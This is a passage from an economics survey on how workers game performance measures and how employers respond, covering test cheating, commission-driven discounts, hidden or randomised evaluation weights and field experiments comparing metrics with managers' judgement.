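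Either sign can occur by chance or have an innocent cause. Among the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, the two signs were only weakly related. Among those with the most suspicious answers, large temporary gains were much more common. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on the cutoff they used for a suspicious class.

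This estimate assumes that the weak relationship would have held in every class if nobody had cheated. It may also be too low. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who cheated crudely by changing six answers for half the class, their method detected the cheating less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who achieved the same gains honestly.

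The district then let them test the method. In spring 2002 it retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows average gains since spring 2001, in points on the test's scale. The gains are for reading, except that the results for randomly chosen classes combine reading and mathematics. The average reading gain across the district was 14.3 points on the original test.

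| Classes | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

A ranking based on scores alone would have put the suspected cheats above the honest teachers whose pupils had made large gains. On the retest, the suspected cheats' classes lost more than half of their gains, while the honest teachers' pupils did slightly better than before. Classes in the second row may have had weak teachers who cheated to hide how little their pupils had learned.

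Cheating also rose when more depended on the scores. In classes whose past scores were one standard deviation below average, each of the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, from a base of 1.1%. In classes equally far above average, where neither policy posed much of a threat, the chance didn't change significantly. This was a strong response to a fairly weak threat, since the district didn't close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, probably because the teacher would have had to handle two sets of answers.

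Jacob and Levitt counted cheating but didn't estimate how much it harmed the pupils. They thought the district could prevent most cheating of this kind quite cheaply with proper test security. In later work, Jacob found that achievement in reading and mathematics rose sharply after the district introduced the policies, so the cheating doesn't show that the policies failed. But schools also responded in ways that better security wouldn't prevent. They placed more pupils in special education, held some back early, and gave less attention to science and social studies.

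### Discounts that paid the salesperson

Business software for large companies can take years to sell. In *The Cost of Comp Plans*, Kwak (2014), who worked in the industry, describes the commission plan as just about the most important thing to a salesperson. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) examined deals at a leading software company whose plan paid a higher commission rate the more a salesperson sold.

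Such a scheme encourages gaming. Suppose a salesperson earns 5% on the first $1 million she sells in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. She has already sold $1 million, and a customer is ready to pay $500,000 for a system but would rather sign next month, when a new quarter begins. If she waits, she will earn 5%, or $25,000. If she offers a 20% discount to get the customer to sign now, she will earn 10% of $400,000, or $40,000. The company would then pay her $15,000 more and lose $100,000 in revenue. Under a constant rate, the discount would only reduce her commission.

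Larkin found that salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them financially. He estimates that the resulting mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of revenue. His checks showed that the pattern was not explained by the company deliberately charging some customers less than others. His estimate of the cost is the clearest in the three cases because the loss appears in the prices, whereas researchers studying the training programme had to estimate what people would have earned without training.

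The company would not necessarily have gained 6% to 8% of revenue by switching to a constant commission rate, because high commissions on large sales totals may also have made salespeople work harder or attracted better salespeople. To judge the whole plan, the company would need to know how much it would have sold under a different plan.

All three reward rules contained a deadline or threshold, so researchers could look for gaming around it. Gaming under a constant rate of pay doesn't produce a similar pattern. The Sears mechanics could have sold needless repairs at the same pace all year, with nothing unusual in the figures at the end of a quarter. The studies show that agents respond to details of a reward rule and can do real damage, but they don't show how common gaming is in ordinary jobs.

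### When employers use judgement

Subjective assessment was common in the same period, even for people whose results are easy to count. Terstiege (2013), in *Objective versus Subjective Performance Evaluations*, cites a study of chief executives' pay at 248 American firms, 190 of which gave the board at least some discretion over bonuses. Other studies he cites found that subjective assessment is more likely in jobs with many tasks, as one would expect from the multitask models.

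In 2004, Michael Gibbs, Kenneth Merchant, Wim Van der Stede and Mark Vargus examined data on 526 department managers at 250 American car dealerships. The dealerships used discretionary bonuses to make up for weaknesses in their quantitative measures and to protect managers' pay against bad luck. These bonuses were more strongly associated with productivity, profit and satisfaction with pay among managers who had been there longer. Gibbs and his co-authors attributed this to trust, which fits the theory of relational contracts. But managers who felt cheated by their bonuses may have left early, in which case those who stayed would look more satisfied even if trust never grew.

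A 2009 study of dealership managers by Gibbs's team, summarised by Heckman and colleagues, found that employers seemed to understand the distortions in their measures. They chose measures that compensated for each other's faults and gave less weight to any that discouraged cooperation or encouraged short-term thinking. This was in effect what Feltham and Xie had recommended. The employers also used discretionary bonuses to counter gaming and neglect of unmeasured work.

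But a manager with discretion may have a target of her own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms who could influence which salespeople stayed and what quotas they had to meet. When a manager was close to her own quota, she had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and give them easier quotas, since losing even a weak salesperson would presumably reduce that quarter's sales. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13% to 15% of decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas. If a firm gives managers discretion to correct a measure of their employees' performance, the managers may therefore use it to meet their own targets.

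In 2008 Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren tested the accuracy of supervisors' judgements by comparing school principals' ratings of teachers with estimates of how much each teacher raised pupils' test scores. Principals could generally identify the teachers who raised scores the most and the least, but they were much worse at telling apart the teachers in between. On this evidence, a principal's opinion could reasonably help to decide who gets an award for outstanding teaching or who needs support, but it would be a poor basis for small differences in everyone's pay.

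The principals gave their ratings confidentially, for research. If pay had depended on the ratings, lobbying and favouritism might have made them less accurate. Test scores are also an imperfect standard for judging the ratings, because a principal who credits a teacher for curiosity or good writing may disagree with the scores and still be right about the teacher's value.

None of these studies assigned measures and judgement to workplaces at random, so they can't show which works better. Simple comparisons are misleading because employers tend to use judgement where their measures are poor. Suppose a dealership with good measures would earn $100,000 from a manager paid by formula and $90,000 from one paid by judgement, while a dealership with poor measures would earn $40,000 by formula and $60,000 by judgement. If every dealership chooses the better method for itself, those that use a formula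 earn $100,000 per manager and those that use judgement earn $60,000. The dealerships that use judgement earn $40,000 less per manager than the others, but they would lose another $20,000 per manager by switching to a formula.

The error can also go the other way, making judgement look better than it is. Firms with valuable long-term relationships can make believable promises about discretionary bonuses, and those relationships may also make them more profitable. Terstiege adds that some employers may choose judgement even when they could measure the work well, because it lets them withhold early results that a worker might exploit. A researcher who adjusted for the quality of each firm's measures would still not know whether the remaining difference in profit came from the method of assessment or from the reasons for choosing it.

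## 2014 to 2025: hiding the formula and discounting the measure

The committee at Maister's law firm kept the weights on its figures secret to stop partners from chasing scores. Jeremy Bentham had recommended something similar for civil service examinations in 1830. He argued that candidates who can't tell which part of the syllabus the examiners will test have to study all of it. By 2004 the government was scoring English hospitals on published lists of precisely defined indicators, and the hospitals had learned to game them. That year Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood applied Bentham's argument to the hospitals in the British Medical Journal, proposing to make assessment more random "at the expense of transparency". Some people who test AI systems keep their questions private for much the same reason.

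Publishing a measure's weights can lead people to game it. The magazine U.S. News ranks American law schools by a fixed, public formula. According to Ederer and colleagues, deans have cut the number of full-time students to raise the median test score of admitted students, and created make-work jobs for their graduates to raise the employment figure. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would disclose less of its method.

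Cases like this show that agents game published rules, but not that they would game hidden rules less. Hiding a rule also makes pay uncertain, which a risk-averse agent dislikes. Ederer and colleagues worked out when the benefit of less gaming outweighs the added risk. They call a scheme opaque if the agent doesn't know its weights when he chooses what to work on.

### Why published rates fail

Suppose a school wants every teacher to teach both reading and mathematics, and tests both. Half the teachers find mathematics easier to teach and half find reading easier, but only the teacher knows which kind she is. A unit of effort on her harder subject counts λ times as much towards her total effort as a unit on the easier one. If she puts in e₁ units on the easier subject and e₂ on the harder, her cost is

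(e₁ + λe₂)²/2

Each test score equals effort plus noise, so neither measure is distorted and the tests leave nothing out. The only problem is that the teacher knows something the school doesn't.

If the school pays the same rate for both scores, every teacher drops her harder subject, since it takes her more effort and earns no more. Let λ be 1.25. A teacher will then teach both subjects only if her harder one pays 1.25 times as much as her easier one. So the school might offer two contracts and let each teacher choose. Contract A, meant for those who find mathematics easier, pays $100 a unit for mathematics and $125 for reading. Contract B reverses the rates.

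But a teacher who finds reading easier would rather have contract A, which pays her $125 a unit for reading, and under it she would teach nothing else. The school can't solve this by changing the fixed sums or the general level of the rates. Each contract is worth more to the other teacher than to the one it is meant for, because it pays the higher rate on the subject the other teacher finds easier. So whichever contract is worth more to its intended teacher is worth even more to the other, who will prefer it to her own. No menu of published, constant rates can get both kinds of teacher to teach both subjects.

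The best such menu either lets everyone specialise or gets one kind of teacher to balance her work while overpaying the other kind. The loss doesn't disappear as the teachers' preferences become weaker. Even if λ is only slightly above 1, some teachers drop a subject completely. This happens partly because the model assumes that a teacher can swap effort between subjects at a fixed rate, but Ederer and colleagues find that published rates still do badly when the subjects are close but imperfect substitutes.

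### Tossing a coin for the weights

Now suppose the school announces that it will pay a rate of β on one subject and kβ on the other, where k is less than 1, and that a coin toss after the tests will decide which subject gets the higher rate. The teacher knows both formulas and the odds. Leaving noise aside, her pay under the two formulas differs by

β(1 − k)(e₁ − e₂)

The risk from the toss is therefore proportional to the gap between her two efforts. If she teaches both subjects equally, the toss makes no difference to her expected pay, so she can reduce this risk by dividing her effort more evenly.

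How far she goes is easiest to see when k is zero and only one subject will count. A teacher who has neglected reading will be poorer if reading comes up, and an extra dollar will then be worth more to her. She shifts effort towards reading until that dollar is worth λ times as much as it would be if mathematics came up, which exactly offsets the extra cost of teaching reading. With exponential utility, this gives

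e₁ − e₂ = ln λ / (rβ)

where r is again her dislike of risk. The table uses λ = 1.25 and β = 1.

| Risk aversion r | Effort on easier subject | Effort on harder subject | Difference in pay from the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Total effort, with the harder subject weighted by λ, is nearly the same in every row. The scheme works because the teacher dislikes risk. A teacher who didn't mind risk would ignore the toss and teach only her easier subject. In the older models, an agent's dislike of risk only made incentives more expensive.

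The school can strengthen the effect by lowering k, which makes the two formulas differ more. If k is above 1/λ, the formulas are too similar and no teacher teaches the subject she finds harder. But lowering k also makes pay depend more heavily on a single noisy score. If r is 4, k is zero, and each score has independent noise with a variance of 0.02, the school pays the teacher only 0.002 to compensate her for the toss itself, but 0.040 to compensate her for the noise. Under a published equal rate that produces the same total effort, it would pay 0.016 for the noise. Most of the extra risk arises because pay no longer averages the two scores.

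Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the school values balance. In the model, value is

(δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

so a higher δ means that the neglected subject matters more. Suppose δ is 3 and one unit of effort on each subject is worth $1,000 to the school. With the rates set as well as possible, the best published menu earns the school about $41 per teacher and the coin toss about $55. A school that knew which subject each teacher found easier would earn $82.

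Ederer and colleagues prove that, if the principal cares enough about balance, the toss does better than every published menu of constant rates in three settings. The first is when the agent only slightly prefers one task. A small difference between the formulas is then enough to even out his efforts, so the principal can still average the measures. The second is when the agent is very risk-averse and the measures are very precise. The third is when the two measures have very little noise or share almost all of it. Averaging would then achieve little, so the principal loses almost nothing by making the formulas as different as possible. As any of these conditions becomes more extreme, her payoff approaches what she would get if she knew the agent's preference.

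The toss does worse than published rates if the principal knows which task each agent prefers, because she can then offer each agent the published rates that suit him. It also does worse if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks. The same is true if his preference between the tasks is at least as strong as her wish for balance (δ no greater than λ), since it is then efficient to let him specialise.

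All these comparisons are with constant rates. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently elaborate published rule could always do better than the toss, but argue that it would be hard to describe and understand. They cite experiments by Johannes Abeler and Simon Jäger in which people chose effort levels further from the most profitable one when the pay scheme was complicated. That is a reasonable objection to elaborate rules, but a school could promise to pay on the worse of the two scores, which any teacher would understand.

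### Choosing the weights afterwards

That simple rule is close to what happens when the principal uses discretion. In the 2014 version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues also study a principal who sees both results and then picks one of the two formulas. She will pick the one that costs her less, so when k is zero, the teacher expects the school to pay her according to her worse score.

She now has two reasons to balance her work. She still can't be sure which subject will count, and the more she concentrates on mathematics, the less likely mathematics is to count. She therefore divides her effort more evenly than under the coin toss, as would any teacher who suspected the school of rigging the coin to save money. She also bears less risk, because the lower of two possible payments varies less than either does alone. If balance is efficient and both schemes get her to teach both subjects,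 the principal does at least as well by choosing afterwards as by tossing a coin.

In Baker and colleagues' 1994 model, the manager's judgement is useful because it contains information that no court can check. In Ederer and colleagues' model, a court can check both results, and discretion helps only because the agent can't predict how the principal will use it. The principal also doesn't need a reputation for generosity, because everybody expects her to choose the cheaper formula and the fixed sum makes up for it. A court could also confirm that she had used one of the two formulas.

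Real discretion is rarely so limited. The partners in the law firm didn't know what formulas the committee might use, and nothing stopped the committee from choosing weights that suited its friends. The model supports uncertainty about a few formulas that treat the tasks symmetrically, but not a general licence to decide afterwards what mattered.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

In the models so far, the principal wants effort. Often she wants information instead, such as which teachers deserve promotion, and agents game the data to look better than they are. Frankel and Kartik (2022) argue in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the data become less informative the more the decision depends on them, so the decision-maker should commit to using them less than seems justified.

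A small linear example shows why. Suppose that teachers' talent has a variance of 1, and that a school wants each teacher's raise to match her talent. It sets the raise at a fixed sum plus w times her pupils' test score. A teacher can inflate the score by m at a cost of m²/(2γ), where γ is her knack for teaching to the test. Since m extra points earn her wm, she chooses m = wγ, and

score = talent + wγ

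If every teacher had the same knack, the school could subtract the inflation and lose nothing. The trouble comes from the differences between them, because a high score may belong to a talented teacher or to one who is good at drilling. Let γ have a variance of 2 and be unrelated to talent. With the fixed sum adjusted for average inflation, the school's average squared error is

(1 − w)² + 2w⁴

| Weight w | Variance of scores | Weight the resulting scores would justify | Error |
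|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.375 |
| 0.59 | 1.70 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 2 |

A school that studied scores from years when nothing depended on them would find that they matched talent perfectly. It would then set w at 1, and its raises would be worse than if it had ignored the scores, which is the kind of failure Goodhart warned about. If the school kept re-estimating the weight from new data, the weight would eventually settle at 0.59, where the scores are just informative enough to justify it.

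The school can do better still by lowering the weight to 0.5, which is the best weight. At 0.59 it is making the best use of the scores it has, so a slight reduction does almost no harm, and teachers respond by inflating less. But with less inflation, the scores at 0.5 would justify a weight of 0.67. Once teachers have acted, the school could cut that year's error to 0.33 by raising the weight. If teachers expect it to do that, they will inflate more from the start, so the school has to commit to 0.5 in advance.

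Prendergast and Topel's case for bureaucracy rests on the same reasoning, since a supervisor's bias also grows with the weight on her opinion. Frankel and Kartik list that paper among related models in their slides, *Improving Information*, which also cover markets. A single school might keep to a rule, but competing lenders each do best to use credit scores fully, and together they end up in the position of the school at 0.59. Frankel and Kartik mention government policy or collusion as ways to make decisions more accurate.

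In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2025) considers another remedy, in which an intermediary sees several pieces of data and passes on only a combined score. The best score gives some pieces less weight than they seem to warrant, to discourage distortion, and gives others more, so that the score is right on average.

Suppose that inspectors also rate each teacher, and that their ratings can't be gamed but contain errors with a variance of 1. A school that sees both the test score and the rating will settle on weights of 0.50 and 0.25, with an error of 0.25. If an examination board instead combines the two with weights of about 0.44 and 0.33 and tells the school only the total, teachers inflate their test scores less, and the error falls to about 0.24. If the school could see the separate figures, it would be tempted to use weights of about 0.57 and 0.22, and teachers would go back to inflating.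 Because it sees only the total, which is right on average, it uses that total without adjusting it. The improvement is small, but it doesn't depend on the school keeping a promise. A board that had only the test score couldn't help in this way, because the school would scale the discounted score back up.

### Replacing measures before agents learn them

In this example, the school knows that teachers can inflate their scores, and the teachers already know how. In practice, people often need time to learn how to game a measure, and an employer can keep changing it. In *Learning to game the system*, Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2021) ask when a firm should do this. In their model, a worker learns how to game the measure by trying.

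The worker has two tasks, and the firm needs both. Besides total output, the firm watches a performance measure that is more sensitive to one of the tasks, but at first neither side knows which. A worker who skips a task without being caught learns which one he can safely neglect, and the firm doesn't know he has learned this. At a cost, the firm can switch to a new measure at the end of any period, which makes what he learned useless.

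The firm rewards the worker with an unwritten bonus, so its policy depends on how much the two sides value their future together. If they value it highly, the firm can promise a bonus large enough to make him do both tasks, and it never needs to change the measure. If they value it very little, no promise is believable and the relationship ends. If they value it moderately and switching measures isn't too expensive, the best policy is to replace the measure with the same probability in every period, and the worker does both tasks throughout. The firm discards measures that nobody has yet gamed, because the prospect of replacement makes learning to game them unprofitable.

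A calculation suggests why changing the measure at random works better here than changing it on a schedule. Suppose that knowing what to neglect saves the worker $100 of effort a month, and that he values a dollar next month at 95 cents today. If the firm changes the measure every ten months, a discovery in the first month is worth $703 to him. If the firm changes it with a one-in-ten chance each month, it pays for a switch just as often on average, but a discovery is never worth more than $590.

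The answer can change if workers learn to game a measure mainly by working under it. Li and colleagues find that the firm may do better in that case to keep the measure for a fixed time and then definitely replace it, even though some gaming will occur before the change. They think this fits the Department of Labor's revisions of its job-training measures, though trial and error explains those revisions equally well. They also point to General Electric, which overhauled its evaluation system from time to time starting in the 1970s. The company did so to emphasise different goals, not because employees were gaming the existing system, so the example fits the policy they predict but not the reason for it.

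Sometimes a firm can't replace the measure because output is the only meaningful one and some tasks matter more for output than others. Li and colleagues find that the firm may then want to reveal which task matters and ask for only that one from then on. This also makes private knowledge worthless, but the firm gives up the other task. For some levels of patience, the firm should randomize when it discloses, so two identical firms can perform differently for years because one happened to disclose earlier.

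### Secrecy, fairness and who bears the risk

One complaint about opaque schemes is that people should know the rules by which others judge them. An agent who doesn't know the weights can't plan his work or easily contest a mistake. Hidden weights also make favouritism harder to detect. If the weights are fixed instead of random, somebody may leak them, and then only people with the right connections will know them.

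A coin toss avoids much of this. The school can publish both formulas and the odds in advance, toss the coin in public, and show each teacher how it calculated her pay. The scheme needs secrecy only until she has done the work, just as an examination board can publish its questions after the examination. The law also allows some vagueness for similar reasons. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that in tax law and private contracts, vague standards are harder to game than precise rules.

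A principal can discount manipulable data without hiding anything from the agent. In the example with a weight of 0.5, the school wants teachers to know the weight, because they inflate their scores less only if they believe the school will use it. Ball's intermediary hides the separate figures from the decision-maker, but the agent can know the whole formula. So a principal who must give reasons for her decisions can still limit gaming, provided that she has other information or can stick to the lower weight.

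The complaint about risk is harder to answer. In the row of the table with r = 4, a teacher who finds mathematics easier and one who finds reading easier do equally valuable work. But if mathematics is drawn, and a rate of 1 means $1,000 a unit, the first can expect $229 in performance pay and the second $173. In the model, the school compensates teachers in advance for this risk through the fixed sum, because they could otherwise refuse the job. A public hospital can't refuse to take part in a government's assessment, so unless its budget makes up for the uncertainty, the lottery leaves the hospital worse off while the government benefits.

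## 2017 to 2023: field experiments comparing metrics with managers' judgement

Comparisons between firms are misleading when firms choose their own method of assessment. Researchers can avoid this by assigning methods to workplaces at random. Brown and Andrabi (2022) did this in 234 private schools in Pakistan for *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*. They knew of no earlier study of employees in any sector that had isolated the effect of purely subjective incentives. Brown (2025) still lists the study as a working paper.

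### Teachers' raises in Pakistan

The schools belong to one large chain that serves well-off families. In the control schools, every teacher of a core subject got a raise of 5%. In the others, a teacher's raise depended on her rank within her school. The top 10% of teachers got a raise of 10%, the next 30% got 7%, the middle 45% got 5%, the next 13% got 2%, and the bottom 2% got nothing. These brackets give an average raise of about 5.6%, slightly more than the flat raise, whether managers or tests decide the ranking.

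In some schools the manager, a principal or vice-principal, ranked the teachers. Managers could judge as they liked, but they had to give each teacher between four and ten criteria in advance, such as improving pupils' spoken English or helping to plan an after-school event. In other schools the ranking depended on pupils' progress in tests. The researchers compared each pupil with everyone in the chain who had started at the same level, so teachers didn't lose out by having weak pupils. They then averaged the results over all of a teacher's pupils and two terms.

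The contracts covered calendar year 2018. Control teachers also received feedback on their performance halfway through, so feedback alone can't explain any differences. The chain wanted more schools to use managers' ratings, so Brown and Andrabi assigned schools to rating-based, test-based and flat raises in a 4:1:1 ratio.

In January 2019 they tested the pupils and surveyed their attitudes. The table shows each scheme's effects relative to flat raises, in standard deviations. The last column gives the probability of a gap between the two schemes at least as large as the one observed if both had the same effect.

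| Outcome | Test-based raises | Managers' ratings | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, all questions | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.89 |
| Questions from outside tests | +0.12 | +0.09 | 0.43 |
| Questions on the previous year's work | +0.19 | +0.14 | 0.38 |
| Social and emotional development | −0.03 | +0.02 | 0.09 |
| Love of learning | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile, and is close to the average effect of performance pay in earlier research on teachers. The January test also counted towards raises in the test-based schools, so coaching could have produced the gain there. But pupils improved about as much or more on material the chain's own exams don't cover, namely questions from outside tests such as PISA and the previous year's work. Memorising answers therefore probably doesn't explain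 the gain, though practice in test technique might help with any question.

It is less certain that the two schemes were equally good for test scores. Relatively few schools had test-based raises, and the paper's figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.08 on the difference between the schemes, so either could have been better by nearly as much as the whole measured gain.

Brown and Andrabi conclude that test-based raises harmed pupils' social and emotional development, but the evidence for overall harm is fairly weak. The fall of 0.03 compared with flat raises could easily be chance, and the gap of 0.05 between the two performance schemes is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is stronger that pupils were more likely to want to change schools when their teachers' raises depended on test scores rather than managers' ratings. That difference is significant at the 1% level.

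Recordings of lessons suggest why. Brown and Andrabi's team filmed 6,800 hours of teaching and scored it on a standard seven-point scale. Under flat raises, teachers spent 0.14 minutes of each 20-minute observation preparing pupils for tests. Test-based raises increased this about fivefold, but still to less than 4% of the lesson. Teachers on test-based raises also lectured more, and yelled at and punished pupils more. They scored about 0.1 points lower on both classroom atmosphere and how far lessons centred on pupils. The opponents of test-based pay in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example had predicted something similar.

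Teachers whose managers rated them showed none of these changes. Both they and the teachers with test-based raises did more than the control group to adapt lessons to pupils at different levels. The manager-rated teachers also came to work on about six more days than the control group's 145, although that estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

### How judgement matched the tests

Rewarding teachers on their managers' judgement raised test scores as much as paying for scores directly, partly because the managers cared about scores too. When Brown and Andrabi asked managers to rate imaginary teachers, the managers gave pupils' progress in tests about twice as much weight as either classroom discipline or attendance. The trial therefore compared test scores with judgement that already took test scores into account.

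To explain the results further, Brown and Andrabi use Baker's model but change the role of noise. In the older theory, noise is costly because agents dislike risk. In these schools, it would weaken the incentive even for a teacher who didn't mind risk. The brackets fixed how much raises varied, so the more the ranking depended on luck, the less it could depend on effort. In their simplified version,

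variance of measure = (incentive strength)² × variance of effort + variance of noise

Suppose the measure has a variance of 4 and teachers' effort has a variance of 1. Without noise, the incentive strength is 2. If noise accounts for 3 of the 4, the incentive strength falls to 1, so teachers have half as much reason to work hard.

Teachers thought managers' ratings were less noisy than test results. When rated by managers, they were more likely to agree that hard work would earn them more and less likely to feel that their raise was out of their control, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations.

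To estimate how much noise matters, Brown and Andrabi asked teachers how accurately their manager would rate three of their colleagues. An inaccurate manager should make raises noisier only in schools where her ratings determine them. Using this difference between schools, they estimate that one standard deviation more perceived noise lowers test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations and cuts teachers' working time by 13 hours a week. The second figure is hard to believe, because teachers in the control group worked about 40 hours a week and neither performance scheme noticeably changed the hours that the schools' clocks recorded. Managers' accuracy was also a weak predictor of perceived noise, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

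To test for distortion, the researchers used criteria that managers had written before anyone knew which scheme each school would get. When managers had emphasised test targets and their ratings then determined raises, pupils did better in tests but worse on social and emotional development (coefficients of 0.19 and −0.16, the latter significant only at the 10% level). An emphasis on teachers' professional development also improved test scores, with no detectable harm. So a manager who cares mainly about test results can distort teaching in much the same way as pay based on test scores.

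These estimates imply that lower noise under managers' ratings should have raised test scores by 0.024 compared with test-based raises, while less emphasis on tests should have lowered them by 0.03. Together, these effects almost exactly match the actual difference of −0.006, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because the difference is close to zero and both estimates are imprecise. For social and emotional development, noise and distortion account for less than half of the gap.

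The scheme's success also depended on how accurately the manager judged teachers. On average, teachers thought their managers misjudged colleagues by 0.8 of a step on the five-step scale of raises. For the least accurate fifth of managers, the figure was more than two steps, enough to turn a 7% raise into a 2% one. Brown and Andrabi found no effect of subjective pay on test scores in these managers' schools. This fits their estimate that noise weakens incentives, though the group was too small to rule out an effect.

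### What the fixed raises ruled out

The brackets turned the scheme into a fixed bonus pool, which removed two of the main theoretical objections to judgement. A lenient manager couldn't raise everyone's pay, and neither she nor the chain could save money by denying that teachers had worked well. So the results may not apply to managers who can give any raise they like or who profit from giving small ones.

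Brown and Andrabi report from a separate paper that when managers' ratings determined raises, men received ratings 10% higher than women with similar conduct and results. There was no gap when managers gave ratings only as feedback. This fits Prendergast and Topel's model, in which bias grows with the stakes. Monitoring teachers more often greatly reduced the bias. Teachers rated by managers were no more likely than those with test-based raises to say that their scheme favoured certain people.

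These managers were also unusually well placed to judge their teachers. They observed each one 4.7 times a year on average, almost twice as often as principals in a comparison sample of American schools, and spent about a third of their working hours overseeing staff.

### Hiding the evaluator in China

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when workers don't know whose opinion will count. The Pakistani teachers had known whose opinion would decide their raises. The study looked at a Chinese government programme that hires more than 30,000 graduates a year on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Most of these workers want a permanent post afterwards, and about 40% in the two provinces studied get one.

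Each worker has two supervisors of equal rank, a Communist Party secretary and an administrative head. Both give her work, but normally only one writes the evaluation that affects her chances of staying, and she knows which one. There are many stories of workers engaging in influence activities, such as making tea for that supervisor or collecting his children from school. Workers may also try to influence him by doing useful tasks for him at the expense of equally useful tasks for the other supervisor.

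For each of 3,785 workers, the researchers picked one of the two supervisors at random to be the evaluator. They told two-thirds of the workers which supervisor they had picked at the start of the cycle, in September 2017. They told the rest that a draw at the end would decide, so each supervisor had a 50% chance of being the evaluator. They didn't tell the supervisors in either group.

The reasoning resembles Ederer and colleagues' coin toss, but it doesn't require workers to dislike risk. In de Janvry and colleagues' model, a worker divides her time between work that both supervisors value, work that only one sees, and flattery. Work that both value helps her whichever supervisor evaluates her, while effort aimed at one is wasted if the draw picks the other.

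Suppose she has one unit of time, and each unit of effort adds one point to her score from any supervisor who sees or enjoys it. Each kind of effort is a burden to her equal to half the square of its amount. Flattery adds nothing to her performance, but the other two kinds of effort count fully towards it.

| | She knows the evaluator | She doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Work both supervisors value | 1/3 | 2/3 |
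| Work only one supervisor sees | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Flattery | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Performance | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Evaluator's score | 1 | 5/6 |
| Other supervisor's score | 1/3 | 5/6 |

When an employee knows who her evaluator is, he has a much higher opinion of her than his colleague does. Hiding his identity improves her performance but lowers the score he gives her, because she no longer directs all her attention to him. An organisation that looked only at evaluators' scores would think that its staff's performance had become worse.

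As predicted, when workers knew which supervisor would evaluate them, that supervisor gave them significantly better assessments than the other supervisor did. The researchers had picked the evaluator at random, so the two supervisors' assessments should otherwise have been similar on average. There was no such gap among workers who didn't know who their evaluator was.

The researchers measured performance mainly through anonymous assessments by up to five colleagues from the same office. Hiding the evaluator's identity significantly improved performance on these assessments and other indicators. Colleagues' opinions are subjective too, but most colleagues had permanent jobs and so weren't competing with the workers. Most workers also had little reason to flatter their colleagues, because they didn't expect anyone to ask for their colleagues' opinions.

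The evidence is clearest for useful work aimed at the evaluator. Workers who knew the evaluator's identity put more effort into the tasks he assigned, considered them more important, and improved more in the areas he valued. The researchers couldn't observe flattery or favours directly, and they call their evidence for these only suggestive.

About a quarter of the workers dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors moved to other posts. The dropout rate was similar in both groups, and the main results held after correcting for it. A more important limit is that hiding the evaluator works only with two well-informed supervisors who value much of the same work. If both had liked the same flattery, a worker could have used it to win over either one, and the draw would not have discouraged her from trying.

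The trial compared two ways of using judgement and had no objective measure. A good objective measure would have been hard to find for jobs like these. For example, the programme's teachers often taught art, music or the lowest grades, which had no school-wide exams.

### Giving bank managers the figures

*Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) analyses an experiment that a German retail bank ran in 2003. Each branch received a bonus pool that depended on its profits, and the branch manager divided it among the employees. The average bonus was about 3.5% of an employee's quarterly salary. Managers knew their branch's profits but had no systematic figures of each person's contribution, so they had to rely on their impressions.

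The bank wanted to start using individual figures, but it needed the agreement of its works council, the employees' elected representatives. The two sides negotiated and settled on a trial in 23 of more than 250 branches. The bank drew the 23 at random from groups of branches with similar size, growth and profits. Managers in the trial branches could see the profit each employee had earned from each product. The bank told them to set individual targets and to divide the pool according to the results.

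In Manthei and Sliwka's model, the figures can help even if managers are honest and try to be fair. A manager has limited attention, so she watches the most profitable products most closely. The less she sees of someone's work, the more reason she has to assume it was about average. Her ratings therefore reflect only part of any extra effort, especially on minor products.

Suppose loans are twice as profitable as credit cards, and the manager of a small branch can make four observations of each employee. The error in each observation varies as much as the results themselves. Her best choice is to observe loans three times and credit cards once. If the branch has twice as many employees, she can make half as many observations of each. The table shows how much of the reward for extra effort remains in her ratings.

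| | Loans | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Manager sees the figures | 100% | 100% |
| Small branch, no figures | 75% | 50% |
| Large branch, no figures | 63% | 25% |

The figures should therefore help most in large branches and for minor products, and the results roughly matched this prediction. Profits rose by more than 5% in the larger branches, and the gains came from products that had previously made up a smaller share of sales. In the smaller branches, where nearly everyone sold everything, sales of the main products fell while those of minor ones rose, which fits effort substitution.

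After the bank announced the change, employees arranged more appointments with customers, but profits rose only once the individual figures began to count. Manthei and Sliwka infer that employees also gamed the starting date by delaying sales until they could get credit for them. Some of the initial gain was therefore probably business the branches would have done anyway.

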